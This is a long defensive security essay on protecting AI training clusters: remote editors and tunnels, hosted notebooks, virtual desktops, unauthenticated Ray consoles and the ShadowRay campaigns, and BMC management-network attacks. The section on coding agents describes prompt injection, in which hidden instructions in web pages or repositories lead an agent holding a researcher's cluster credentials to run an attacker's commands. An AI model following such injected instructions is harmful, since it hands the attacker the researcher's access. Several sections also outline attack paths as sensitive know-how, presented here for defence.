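A remote editor runs in two parts. With Microsoft's VS Code, the user types in a window on the laptop, while a server component in the cluster opens files, runs commands and hosts most extensions. This has the advantage that source code can stay in the cluster instead of being copied to the laptop. *VSCode's SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a post from the cloud company Fly.io, notes that the component can browse and edit files, start command shells and keep itself running. The post half-jokingly compares it to the remote-access trojans that attackers install.

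Malware on the laptop can use all of these abilities during a session. It may also be able to tamper with the connection's setup script, which VS Code writes to a temporary folder before sending it to the server. VPN Central's *VS Code Remote-SSH Attack Path Lets Compromised Developer Machines Reach Cloud Servers* reports that the security researcher Suman Kumar Chakraborty showed malware could change the script before it was sent, so the server would run the attacker's code after the user had passed the second factor. This account is second-hand, and Microsoft reportedly considered the behavior consistent with the product's design. The attack adds little to what malware could do in an open terminal, though the user might be less likely to notice it. An altered extension or startup file on the server could keep running the attacker's code afterwards.

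Connecting to a compromised server also puts the user's own computer at risk. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code Remote* warns that such a server could run code there, and tells users to connect only to machines they trust. *Vibe Hacking*, by the security company Calif, describes a test in which this happened. The testers had taken over a server that was supposed to be isolated, but a developer was connecting to it with Cursor, an editor based on VS Code. An extension on the server could tell the editor to open a terminal on the developer's laptop, type a command and press Enter. This worked with default settings and gave the testers a path into the internal network.

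In an AI facility, a firewall that lets laptops open connections to the cluster, but not the reverse, therefore doesn't protect the laptops. Calif suggests that the editor ask the user before a remote extension opens or types into a local terminal. Until it does, a cautious operator would allow remote editors only on servers it trusts about as much as the laptops.

Drexel CCI's *Configure VSCode to connect securely to Tux* warns of a further risk on shared servers, where any other user can connect to VS Code's default channel. The university requires its users to switch to a more private type of channel.

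Editors can also connect without SSH. Microsoft's *Developing with Remote Tunnels* describes tunnels in which the cluster machine connects outward to a Microsoft service, and the researcher reaches the machine through that service from anywhere. Rules that block incoming traffic don't stop the tunnel, because it needs no incoming connection. Microsoft requires the person connecting to use the account that created the tunnel, but this can be a personal GitHub account. In that case, the company can't close the tunnel by disabling the employee's work account.

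University of Florida Research Computing directs cluster users who want to run applications to these tunnels, because its login servers limit such use. MITRE's *Remote Access Tools*, an entry in a catalog of attackers' methods, includes the same kind of tunnel and lists a file it leaves in the user's home directory as a sign of its use. A researcher following the university's advice would create the same file, so it is a useful warning sign only where the operator has banned tunnels. Microsoft's company-wide policies for restricting tunnels work only on Windows machines, so they are little help on a Linux cluster. Blocking the tunnel service's addresses is more reliable, and an operator that allows outgoing traffic only to listed destinations already blocks them.

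### Hosted notebooks

With a hosted notebook, the laptop needs only a browser. JupyterHub, a common system for this, gives each researcher a notebook server in the cluster and puts all the servers behind one web address. Web pages, code and results cross the boundary, along with any file the researcher downloads.

An attacker who controls the researcher's laptop can run code in an open notebook and download whatever the researcher can read. The notebook server may keep running after the researcher closes the browser, and a copied cookie or token may still open it. Some links contain the token, so anyone who receives the link can use the token. This is especially risky if the notebook is exposed to the internet. JupyterHub has rejected tokens in links by default since version 5.0.

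The browser protects the laptop fairly well from a compromised notebook server. A web page can't normally open a terminal on the laptop or read its files, so an attacker would have to exploit a browser flaw or persuade the researcher to run something.

Other researchers' notebooks are more exposed. JupyterHub's *Security Overview* describes a system designed for modest groups of "semi-trusted" users. By default, all notebooks share one web domain, so browsers treat them as a single site and relax the rules that normally keep sites apart. In older versions, an attacker who controlled one notebook server could send a colleague a link that signed the colleague in to that server. The attacker could then use the server's pages to try to send requests to the colleague's own notebook with the colleague's cookies. Other defenses block some of these requests, but JupyterHub does not guarantee protection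 between users unless each has a separate subdomain.

An AI company should turn on JupyterHub's per-user subdomains even if it trusts its researchers, because a researcher with a compromised laptop is effectively an untrusted user. It should also turn on encryption between JupyterHub's components, which is off by default, and stop researchers from changing the software that runs their notebook servers. Researchers can still install packages for their own code, because JupyterHub lets that code run in a separate environment.

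### Virtual desktops

A virtual desktop keeps the files, editor and browser inside the facility. In the strictest setup, the researcher's laptop sends only keystrokes and mouse movements and receives only images.

Many products also offer a shared clipboard and file transfer. If the operator allows both, malware can copy files out almost as easily as over SSH, and a compromised desktop may be able to read what the researcher copies on the laptop. Without these features, a compromised desktop has few ways to attack the laptop unless the laptop's viewing program has a flaw. A reasonable middle ground is to let researchers paste text into the desktop but block copying out of it.

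Blocking file transfer makes bulk theft much slower, though malware can still record the screen. Suppose an attacker runs a program in the desktop that displays a file as black and white squares, each four pixels wide, on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels:

(1920 / 4) × (1080 / 4) = 129,600 squares, or about 16 KB per image

If the laptop can read five images a second, it receives about 81 KB per second, and the 500 GB rounded copy of the checkpoint would take about 71 days of continuous display. This is a rough estimate, because smaller squares would speed up the transfer and image compression could corrupt the data. By contrast, malware could capture a 10 KB file of training code, perhaps 200 lines, in four screenshots.

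Misuse is harder to prevent than copying. Malware can type into an open desktop, so it can submit a job, delete a checkpoint or alter training code. It could also send the weights out over the cluster's internet connection, avoiding the limit on how much data can be copied through the screen. A virtual desktop therefore protects weights only if the operator also restricts outbound traffic from the cluster. Most virtual desktops keep running after the researcher disconnects, so an attacker who can sign in again will find the same programs open.

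Attackers can also target the gateway in front of the desktops without going through a user's laptop. In June 2025, Citrix disclosed a flaw in NetScaler, a product that many companies use as the entry point for virtual desktops and VPNs. The flaw, which security researchers called CitrixBleed 2, made the gateway return fragments of its memory that could include other users' session tokens. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerabilities in Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2025) warned that an attacker with such a token could bypass sign-in, including the second factor.

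*NetScaler Critical Security Updates for CVE-2025-6543 and CVE-2025-5777* (Shetty, 2025) gives the vendor's account. Citrix published a fix for CVE-2025-5777 on June 17 and knew of no attacks using the flaw as of June 26. On July 10, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Customers who ran their own gateways could fix it only by upgrading.

Upgrading did not cancel tokens that attackers had already stolen, so Citrix also told customers to end open desktop sessions. The Hacker News (2025) advised ending all sessions and noted that the flaw leaves none of the usual traces of malware. Many organizations had not ended sessions after the first CitrixBleed, a flaw from 2023. Attackers then used old tokens to get into patched systems, according to Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant, cited by SC Media.

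CitrixBleed 2 supports adding a second check behind the gateway, such as a new sign-in at the desktop itself. It is a weak argument for choosing SSH over remote desktops, since the same product was also vulnerable when companies used it as a VPN.

### Coding agents with cluster credentials

A *coding agent* is a program in which an AI model reads files, writes code and runs commands for the user, often with the user's permissions. If a researcher's keys are loaded or an SSH connection is open, the coding agent's commands can reach the cluster without another sign-in.

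This gives attackers a way in without malware. They can use *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a web page or code repository and hoping that the model follows them. OpenSSH can ask the researcher to confirm each use of a key, but Miller considers it fairly easy to trick people into approving a request, especially if the attacker knows when they expect one. A researcher whose coding agent opens connections all day would expect requests often, which would give an attacker many chances.

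Developers increasingly run coding agents on remote machines to protect their laptops, according to Calif. This keeps the agent away from the laptop's files, but if the developer watches the agent through a remote editor, an attacker who takes over the remote machine can reach the laptop through the editor's connection. Watching through a browser or a virtual desktop would be safer.

It would be better still to give the coding agent its own account in the cluster, with credentials that expire quickly and no access to valuable checkpoints. Administrators could then tell the agent's actions from the researcher's in the logs. But an agent is much less useful if it can't submit jobs or read training logs, so most companies would probably allow small jobs under a quota. The quota limits the damage from one bad instruction, although small jobs can still leak research code.

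### The cost of a locked desktop

Researchers have good reasons to dislike locked desktops. In a virtual desktop, each keystroke has to travel to the facility and come back as an image, so if the round trip takes 80 milliseconds, every letter appears at least that late. In a remote editor, letters appear as soon as the researcher types them, which is part of what Microsoft means by "a local-quality development experience". A locked desktop without a clipboard also prevents researchers from copying an error message into a search engine or a chat with a colleague.

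If a locked desktop delayed each of 200 researchers by 20 minutes in an eight-hour day, the company would lose the work of about eight people. The 20 minutes is only an illustration. Thiergart's warning about productivity was also a judgment rather than a measurement, and it concerned government-style secrecy more than locked desktops.

Locked desktops can also weaken security, because people look for ways around tools that slow them down. A researcher who photographs the screen or starts an editor tunnel has opened a route for data that the operator doesn't know about, and egress rules can block only the tunnel.

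### Choosing between them

| Method | What crosses the boundary | Attacker on the laptop, live session | After the session ends | Compromised host against the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | Text, files, forwarded traffic | Runs commands, copies files, reaches other servers | Added key, background connection or leftover programs | Little, unless the researcher uses agent or graphics forwarding |
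| Remote editor | Files, commands, editor messages | As for SSH | As for SSH, plus altered extensions or a tunnel | Can run commands on it |
| Hosted notebook | Web pages, code, results, downloads | Runs code, downloads files | Copied cookie or token | Mostly confined to the browser; colleagues' notebooks are more at risk |
| Virtual desktop, no clipboard or file transfer | Images, keystrokes, mouse movements | Runs commands, copies slowly from the screen | New sign-in or stolen gateway token | Little, unless the viewing program has a flaw |

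A locked virtual desktop seems justified for the few researchers who work directly with the most valuable checkpoints. Others could use remote editors on a development cluster that holds nothing as valuable, which would spare most staff the inconvenience of a locked desktop. Administrators need stricter arrangements, usually a separate computer for administrative work.

A company could test whether this division is right in two ways. It could give testers the same compromised laptop under each connection method, then record how quickly they reach a checkpoint, how much data they remove and whether they can return the next day. It could also assign similar research teams to different methods for a month or two, and compare how many experiments they finish and how many exceptions they request. If the testers submit harmful jobs just as easily from a locked desktop, the company should put more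 effort into controlling jobs and egress. If the teams with locked desktops finish nearly as many experiments as the others, the company could extend the desktops to more staff.

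## Orchestration consoles that trust the network

However researchers connect, they submit jobs through the control plane, which starts them on the GPU nodes. In the example facility, the attacker needed a researcher's key to submit a job. But some widely used control-plane software has required no key by default, because its makers expect the surrounding network to keep strangers out. With that default, anyone who can connect to the software can send it commands. Whether this is acceptable depends on who can reach the service, and many operators have misjudged who can.

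### What a console can do

A scheduler needs permission to start programs on every node it manages, so anyone who can submit jobs to it can run code on those nodes without logging in to them. A dashboard that accepts jobs lets its users do the same, even if most staff only use it to look at graphs.

A job can also read the file systems attached to its node, use the node's cloud permissions and read any passwords that operators have put in its settings. With an ordinary batch scheduler, file permissions still limit what the job can read. But Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, has no access controls for developers who share a cluster and doesn't try to isolate their jobs from each other, according to its security documentation. A stranger who reaches a shared Ray cluster could therefore access every project's files.

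### The dispute over Ray

In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, soon fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, is that Ray's job-submission interface doesn't check who is calling it. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* quotes a researcher at the security firm Bishop Fox, who said an attacker needs only basic Python and access to the right ports "from the Internet or from a local network".

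In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale denied that this was a vulnerability, because Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. It argued that anyone allowed to contact the dashboard is already allowed to run code, so the missing check gives them no extra power. On this view, the security boundary is outside the cluster, and operators must keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. Anyscale also feared that a built-in check would provide only "the facade of security" and that users would rely on it too much. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

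The argument works for legitimate users, but trusting the network also means that one mistake in its rules gives a stranger the whole cluster. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), still marks it "disputed". Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so a company could scan its systems, find nothing wrong and still have an open cluster.

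### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using open Ray clusters for at least seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The earliest sign of the campaign dated from September 5, 2023, before the flaw was public. The victims included companies and institutions in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma.

The attackers mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but Oligo also found evidence that they had copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. They could reach much more, including models, production databases, private SSH keys and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some clusters had administrator rights over Kubernetes. Oligo valued the affected machines at almost $1 billion, based on cloud rental prices of up to $858,480 per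 machine per year. That figure is a rough price for the hardware, and the attackers will have earned far less.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that was still exploiting the same weakness in November 2025. The attackers submitted jobs through the open interface, then used Ray's scheduling functions to run their software on every node in a cluster. They didn't have to break into the other nodes, because Ray is designed to run code across a cluster. They also used error messages from failed attempts, recorded in Ray's job history, to correct their code.

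To avoid detection, the attackers' software typically used about 60% of a cluster's capacity, and on some machines Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while a miner was running. Infected clusters searched the internet for other open clusters. One victim had more than a thousand active machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers took database passwords, including one that gave full control of a production database. One compromised server was connected to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have copied it, but neither Oligo report documents the theft of a particular model. This is only slightly reassuring for an AI company, because an intruder looking for models would have found them in that archive.

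The attackers fetched their software from GitLab. After GitLab removed their account on November 5, they moved to GitHub within days, and when GitHub blocked them on November 17, they were back within two hours. Restricting a cluster to a list of allowed internet sites would probably have blocked their mining traffic. It might still have allowed the downloads, because researchers often need GitHub and an operator might well put it on the list.

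### How many clusters were open

The published counts differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. Oligo counted clusters that attackers had already taken over. In *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), the internet-scanning company Censys counted visible dashboards but couldn't determine which versions they ran. The 2025 figures come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

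| Date | Source | Unit | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Oligo Security | Compromised clusters | Examination of exposed clusters, including their job histories | Hundreds, with thousands of servers |
| March 2024 | Censys | Hosts with an exposed dashboard | Censys' own internet scans | 315 |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Exposed servers | Shodan search | Over 200,000 in one passage, over 230,000 in another |

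The two counts from 2024 could both be right, because a cluster normally has one dashboard, and 315 dashboards could belong to clusters with thousands of machines in total.

The 2025 figure needs more caution. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that some of the 230,000 servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and that only a portion are confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. The campaign was clearly real, but the figure is not a count of its victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz also describe the increase as tenfold, but growth from their starting point of a few thousand servers would be much larger. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if the problem looks big.

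### The same mistake in other tools

Open consoles were a problem before Ray. In February 2018, the cloud security company RedLock reported that intruders had mined cryptocurrency in Tesla's cloud environment through a Kubernetes console with no password. One of the containers the console controlled held credentials for Tesla's Amazon cloud account, where the company stored telemetry and other data. As in the Ray attacks, the open console gave intruders computing power and then access to stored secrets.

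In June 2020, Microsoft described a similar campaign against Kubeflow, a set of tools for running machine learning on Kubernetes. By default, users could reach Kubeflow's dashboard only through a tunnel into the cluster. Some operators found this inconvenient and exposed the dashboard to the internet through a public load balancer, which passes outside traffic to machines inside the cluster. Attackers then used the dashboard to start mining software on dozens of clusters.

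A Jupyter notebook server without a sign-in has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it is designed to run whatever a visitor types. Attackers have also targeted more recent tools. In August 2026, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to its list of exploited flaws. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), attackers could run code in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 without signing in. Later that month, TWCERT/CC's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (KEV)* weekly report included a flaw in MLflow, which records training runs and tracks finished models. These listings show that attackers use such flaws, but not how many servers are open.

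### How a private console becomes reachable

Operators rarely expose a console on purpose. Often the software accepts connections on every network its server belongs to, though it could listen on just one. Many deployment templates that companies copy set up Ray's dashboard this way, and Oligo also found the setting in official instructions for running Ray on Kubernetes. If the server is connected to both the cluster and the office network, staff laptops can then reach the dashboard.

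A load balancer can widen the exposure, as it did with Kubeflow. Someone may create one only to reach the dashboard from home, but a public address lets anyone connect unless another rule limits access. Administrators can forbid such addresses centrally in cloud accounts, which helps when many teams create their own clusters.

Forwarded ports are harder to track because individual developers set them up. A developer might forward the dashboard's port to a shared server so a colleague can look at a job. If the forwarded port accepts connections from any machine, everyone who can reach the shared server can also reach the dashboard. The connection can stay open long after both developers have forgotten about it.

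### Through a browser on a staff laptop

An attacker may be able to reach a console that the operator never exposed. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes how a malicious web page or advertisement could send commands to Ray through a visitor's browser. The attack uses *DNS rebinding*, named after the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses.

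A browser lets a page communicate freely with the site it came from, and identifies that site by name. After the page has loaded, the owner of a malicious site can change the address behind the name to that of a machine on the visitor's private network. The browser still treats this as the same site. The page's requests come from an employee's laptop, so a firewall that trusts the office network lets them through, and the attacker doesn't need to install malware on the laptop or steal a password.

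Ray was designed to reject commands from browsers, but it identified them by the User-Agent header, which web pages could change in Firefox and Safari. A bug in Chrome happened to prevent this. The flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affected both Ray installations on developers' own machines and clusters inside corporate networks. Ray fixed it in version 2.52.0, in November 2025.

On August 17, 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. It is unclear how often the attacks work. The security vendor GajShield reports that Bitsight, another security company, observed an error in one botnet's version of the attack, which would probably have made it fail.

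In the zoned version of the example facility, this attack would fail against the scheduler because laptops can't connect to it directly. A researcher could undo that protection by browsing the web from a virtual desktop inside the facility, which puts the browser inside the firewall. Forwarding the dashboard's port to a laptop over SSH, a method Ray recommends, could also undo it. The tunnel is encrypted, but it makes the dashboard available as if it were running on the laptop, where a malicious page might reach it.

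### What Ray has changed

Version 2.52.0 also added the authentication that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. Every request must carry a token, a secret string shared across the cluster. A malicious web page doesn't have the token, so the token requirement gives some protection against browser attacks even if another flaw is found.

The first version left token authentication off unless the operator enabled it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it "opt-out", which seems to be a slip, since Anyscale described it as opt-in in August 2026. The security company VulnCheck rated the default 9.3 out of 10 for severity in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. The CVE Program then withdrew the entry because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and the entry conflicted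 with one from 2023, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). An operator with an open dashboard is in the same danger despite the withdrawal.

The Ray project has since moved toward its critics' position. According to Ray's guide to token authentication, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for clusters that a script starts on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for every cluster. According to the 2.61 guide, a main node without a token will not start unless the operator has deliberately disabled authentication.

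The token still does much less than a user account. Everyone on a cluster shares the same one, so it can't identify which researcher submitted a job or limit what each may do. It doesn't expire, and changing it requires restarting the cluster, so an employee who leaves during a two-month training run could take a working token along. By default, Ray stores the token unencrypted in the user's home directory, so if a researcher submits jobs from a laptop, malware on that laptop could read it.

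### When the network is enough

A service can reasonably leave authentication to the network if everyone who can reach it is already allowed to do everything it can do. A developer running Ray alone on one machine may meet this condition, although the browser attack shows that a web page open in the developer's browser can also reach the service. A shared research cluster rarely meets it, because researchers have access to different checkpoints, and machines such as the monitoring server may need to read a dashboard without being allowed to start jobs.

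Anyscale was right that a token can't replace network controls, and its documentation still says so. But tens of thousands of users won't all configure their networks correctly, and the cost of requiring a token is small compared with the cost of an open cluster. An operator of an AI facility should use both, and roughly in this order of effect:

1. Remove the routes to the console. It should listen on one internal network and accept connections only from listed machines. This would have kept out both ShadowRay campaigns, whose victims' clusters were open to the internet.
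2. Identify each user. A proxy in front of the console can check the person and the device, as under zero trust, with Ray's token as a second layer. This protects against attackers who are already on the internal network.
3. Give projects that shouldn't see each other's data separate clusters. Ray recommends this because it doesn't isolate jobs, and it limits how much one stolen token can open.
4. Reduce what each job inherits. A job needs the files for its own project, and seldom needs a database password or administrator rights over Kubernetes.
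5. Restrict egress. An internal copy of approved software would let the operator block GitHub along with everything else, at some cost to researchers who want a new package today.
6. Measure GPU use outside Ray, for example from each rack's power consumption. A miner that hides from the dashboard still uses electricity.

Updating Ray is also necessary to fix the browser flaw, but the update doesn't secure a cluster whose operator has turned tokens off. Old versions can remain in saved machine images and long-running notebook environments, and Anyscale advises users to check for them there.

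Some platforms now do part of this work automatically. On Kubernetes, Ray's management software can create and distribute the tokens, and Red Hat has built network isolation and authentication for Ray clusters into version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform. This is probably more reliable than asking every research team to follow a security guide.

Operators can also check for open ports with a tool that Anyscale released after the first ShadowRay report. It runs on a cluster's machines and has an outside server try to connect to them. A clean result doesn't prove that the cluster is unreachable, because a firewall may forward traffic from a different port that the tool doesn't test. By default, the tool tests only access from the internet. Anyscale also published the server's code, so an operator can run the server on the office network to find out whether an ordinary laptop there could reach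 the cluster.

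## Whether management networks need physical separation

An operator should also check whether an ordinary office laptop can reach the out-of-band management network. An intruder on a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) controls the server from beneath its operating system and may keep that control after the operator wipes the disks, whereas an open Ray dashboard lets an intruder run jobs only until someone closes it.

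NIST and NVIDIA differ on whether the management network needs its own hardware. Separate switches and cables solve some problems, but every server still has its own connection to the management network through its baseboard management controller (BMC), which is an especially serious problem in a GPU cluster.

### What a BMC can do

According to Moore (2026), in the Black Hat security conference talk *Lights Out*, one login to a BMC can give access to the server's screen, keyboard, power switch, serial console and firmware. It also gives access to *virtual media*, which presents a file to the server as if it were a USB drive. Administrators use this to install an operating system remotely, but an attacker can use it to start the server from their own image and read any unencrypted disk.

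The BMC has its own processor, memory and flash chip, and it runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the server is switched off. The flash chip holds the BMC's firmware, settings and accounts, so reinstalling the server or replacing its disks doesn't remove an intruder from the BMC. Even a firmware update may fail to do so, because the compromised controller reports its own version. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE's controllers in 2021, which faked the firmware upgrade and stayed in place.

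Most administrators' tools control a BMC through IPMI or Redfish. IPMI sends a hash of an account's password to anyone who names a valid account, before they authenticate. They can then guess the password offline without triggering a lockout. Researchers published this flaw in 2013, but manufacturers can't remove it without departing from the IPMI 2.0 specification. Redfish doesn't have this flaw, though manufacturers have made other mistakes in implementing it. Moore recommends turning IPMI off wherever the hardware allows.

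### What else is on the network

According to NVIDIA, the SuperPOD's out-of-band network also carries management traffic for the InfiniBand compute fabric. An attacker who controlled the fabric manager could disrupt training on every server at once.

The rack power units on the same network also have flaws. In 2023, the security company Trellix reported nine flaws in CyberPower's data center management software and Dataprobe's remotely controlled power units, including some that let an attacker in without a password. In 2026, Moore reported nine more findings in products from Eaton, another maker of power equipment. He also found 875 power units that could be reached from the public internet.

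In a logically separated design, the switches keep the management networks apart, but administrators configure those switches over one of the same networks. An intruder on that network can try to log in to the switches that enforce the separation. The operator should therefore put the switches' management ports in a different segment from the BMCs and, if the company is large enough, assign a separate group of administrators to that segment.

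### Two directions of attack

An attacker on the corporate network has to cross the edge of the cluster to reach a BMC. In the zoned version of the example facility, a firewall there can refuse every laptop except the administrators', and those can connect only to the administrators' gateway. This stops an attacker using a researcher's compromised laptop, but not one who has taken over an administrator's laptop or account.

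The other direction starts inside the cluster:

1. The attacker gets root access on one GPU server, for example with a job that escapes from its container.
2. The attacker contacts that server's BMC over the server's internal connections. On many servers, this needs no BMC password. Moore found that software with root access can add a BMC account, change a password or install firmware.
3. From the BMC, the attacker tries the other BMCs on the same network, using a shared password or an unpatched flaw.
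4. Each BMC that gives way lets the attacker restart its server from an image of their choice, or type at its console.

This traffic never passes through the firewall at the edge, because it starts and ends behind it. Separate cables and switches don't stop the attack either, because the first BMC is a legitimate device on the management network.

*Port isolation*, a switch setting that lets each BMC's port exchange traffic with the gateway and the monitoring server but not with other BMCs, does address step 3. Moore suggests a similar arrangement, giving each device its own VLAN where the network's layout permits. The router above the switches must also block traffic from one BMC to another. In a full SuperPOD, isolation prevents a BMC from directly contacting any of the 1,727 others it could try to reach on an open network.

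The intruder could still attack the machines that connect to the BMC. A monitoring server that signs in to every BMC with the same password would be a good target, since IPMI requires each BMC to store its passwords in a form that anyone with full control of that BMC can recover. Each BMC should therefore have its own password, and the monitoring server's account should be limited to reading temperatures and power use.

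An operator can also try to block step 2. According to Moore, companies that rent out whole servers turn off the main internal channel to the BMC because otherwise a customer could take over the controller and keep control of it after returning the server. An AI company knows its researchers, but it faces a similar risk because their jobs run a great deal of outside code. Turning off the channel may break tools that read sensors or update firmware from within the operating system. Other routes to the BMC may also remain open, because two widely used BMC chips shipped with direct connections into the controller's memory that the manufacturer's firmware has to disable.

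An attacker with root access on a GPU server may already be able to read checkpoints, so the BMC route is not always worth the trouble. It is most useful for reaching other projects' servers, surviving a cleanup or committing sabotage. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* warns that an attacker could spread across a management network and force thousands of servers to restart continuously, which staff could stop only by going to the machines. Eclypsium sells firmware security, but its scenario needs little more than the four steps above.

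If BMCs can send data to the internet, a thief could also use the management network to bypass an output limit on the in-band network. At 1 Gb/s, a common speed for a BMC port, sending the 500 GB rounded copy of the checkpoint would take a little over an hour. The BMC's small processor would probably slow the transfer, and the thief would first have to get the weights from the server to the BMC. Blocking outbound traffic from the management network is a precaution that takes little effort, and ServeTheHome, a publication about server hardware, says that virtually every network of appreciable size already does so.

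### How often BMC firmware fails

Port isolation matters partly because BMCs are not hard to break into. NVIDIA's offensive security team tested firmware made by AMI, whose BMC software many server makers use, and found 18 flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes nine working attacks based on them. One took control of the BMC during a login attempt, before the firmware had checked any password. The firmware lacked protections that other software has routinely used against such attacks for years.

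The team then used the BMC's remote console to change how the server started, which gave them a command line on the server without a username or password. Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved startup software, was already off on this machine, but the team confirmed that the BMC could turn it off by writing directly to the chip that stores the server's startup settings. AMI has since fixed the flaws.

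Attackers have used a different AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025 and which has the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could alter a web request so that the BMC treated it as coming from its own server and required no login. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Eclypsium as saying that the flaw can be exploited over the network or from the server itself. An intruder on one GPU server could therefore use it to take over that server's BMC, then every other unpatched BMC within reach.

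CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025, and gave federal agencies until July 16 to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. The catalog entry doesn't identify victims or explain how the attackers reached the BMCs. AMI's fix had to pass through each server maker before customers could install it. SecurityWeek lists NVIDIA among companies whose products contain AMI's controllers, but Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo.

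In September 2025, the security company Binarly described two ways to bypass the signature check that should keep unapproved firmware off Supermicro's baseboard management controllers (BMCs). One of them defeated an earlier fix. An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC first, so these flaws mainly help an intruder keep access.

Moore's 2026 study is the broadest. He and his colleagues used AI models to help examine firmware from 40 vendors, and confirmed 123 flaws in products from 31 of them. He rates 23 as critical or high severity. Most require a valid login to exploit, but he found four ways to gain administrator access to three vendors' software without one. He also examined NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the network card whose controllers make up two-thirds of the BMCs in a SuperPOD.

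He then scanned devices on the internet and compared them with a set inside companies:

| Measure | Public internet | Inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open without a password through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open without a password, including the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Give out a password hash through IPMI | 18.6% | 47.4% |

Companies' internal devices did worse on every measure. Moore suggests this is partly because the weakest devices on the internet don't last long, and decoys also lower the internet figures. The internal set isn't a random sample, and Moore's company, runZero, sells tools for finding exposed devices. Still, the results are a strong argument against relying on BMCs to protect themselves once an attacker can reach them. A cluster of identical servers would also differ from the average, because a flaw that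 an attacker can exploit in one BMC will probably be exploitable in nearly all of them.

### What US agencies advise

US government guidance doesn't consistently require separate hardware. The NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), which covers routers, switches and similar equipment, describes a physically separate network as the most secure design. In that design, administrators' workstations connect only to the management network. The NSA accepts virtual separation as a cheaper, less secure option for organizations that have assessed their risks, and recommends strong encryption because management traffic could leak onto the operational network.

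The NSA also warns about services shared between the two networks. An attacker who compromises a shared sign-in or logging server can use it to cross from one network to the other, even if the networks have separate switches.

Three years later, the NSA and CISA jointly published advice on securing BMCs. They recommend a VLAN for BMC connections, a short list of machines allowed to contact the BMCs, and little or no internet access, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. The agencies also advise checking for firmware updates monthly or quarterly, and warn that antivirus software and intrusion detection don't help against a compromised BMC. They wrote this for organizations of every kind, many of which had done nothing to protect their BMCs, so for a facility that expects state attackers, the advice is better read as a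 minimum than as a design.

CISA's *BOD 23-02*, a June 2023 directive that binds federal civilian agencies, gives them 14 days to deal with any management interface they find on the public internet. They can move the interface to an internal network, preferably an isolated one, or put a zero-trust gateway in front of it. CISA prefers the gateway and wants it to be separate from the device, so that a flaw in the device doesn't disable the access check. In its guidance on the directive, CISA accepts VLANs and firewalls as ways to take an interface off the internet.

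Later that month, The CyberWire's *Dealing with exposed management interfaces* (2023) reported that a Censys study of more than 50 federal organizations had found hundreds of devices covered by the directive. The directive was clearly necessary, but it concerns only access from the internet. An agency could comply fully and still let any office laptop or compromised BMC reach all its other devices.

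### Shared switches or separate ones

The argument for separate hardware is that both management networks share the central switches in NVIDIA's design. An engineer can accidentally connect the two networks by assigning a port to the wrong segment, and so can an attacker who takes over the system that configures the switches. If each network has its own switches and cables, a change to the in-band network alone can't connect them.

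Physically separate networks can still become connected. Someone can plug a cable into the wrong switch, and the management servers still connect to both networks because their work requires it. The BMC can also undo the separation. Many servers let it use either a dedicated network port or the server's ordinary one, and Moore notes that a single IPMI command switches between them. The BMC would then appear on the in-band network, behind firewall rules written for the server. An operator can catch this by setting an alarm for BMC addresses on in-band switches.

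| Measure | Office laptop to BMCs | GPU server through its BMC to others | Bad change to the central switches | Main network down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall at the edge | Stops all but administrators' machines | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Port isolation | No effect | Stops direct contact between BMCs | Little effect | No effect |
| Internal channel to the BMC turned off | No effect | Closes the easiest first step | No effect | No effect |
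| Separate switches and cables | Still needs a firewall | No effect | Keeps the networks apart | Helps if the way in is separate too |

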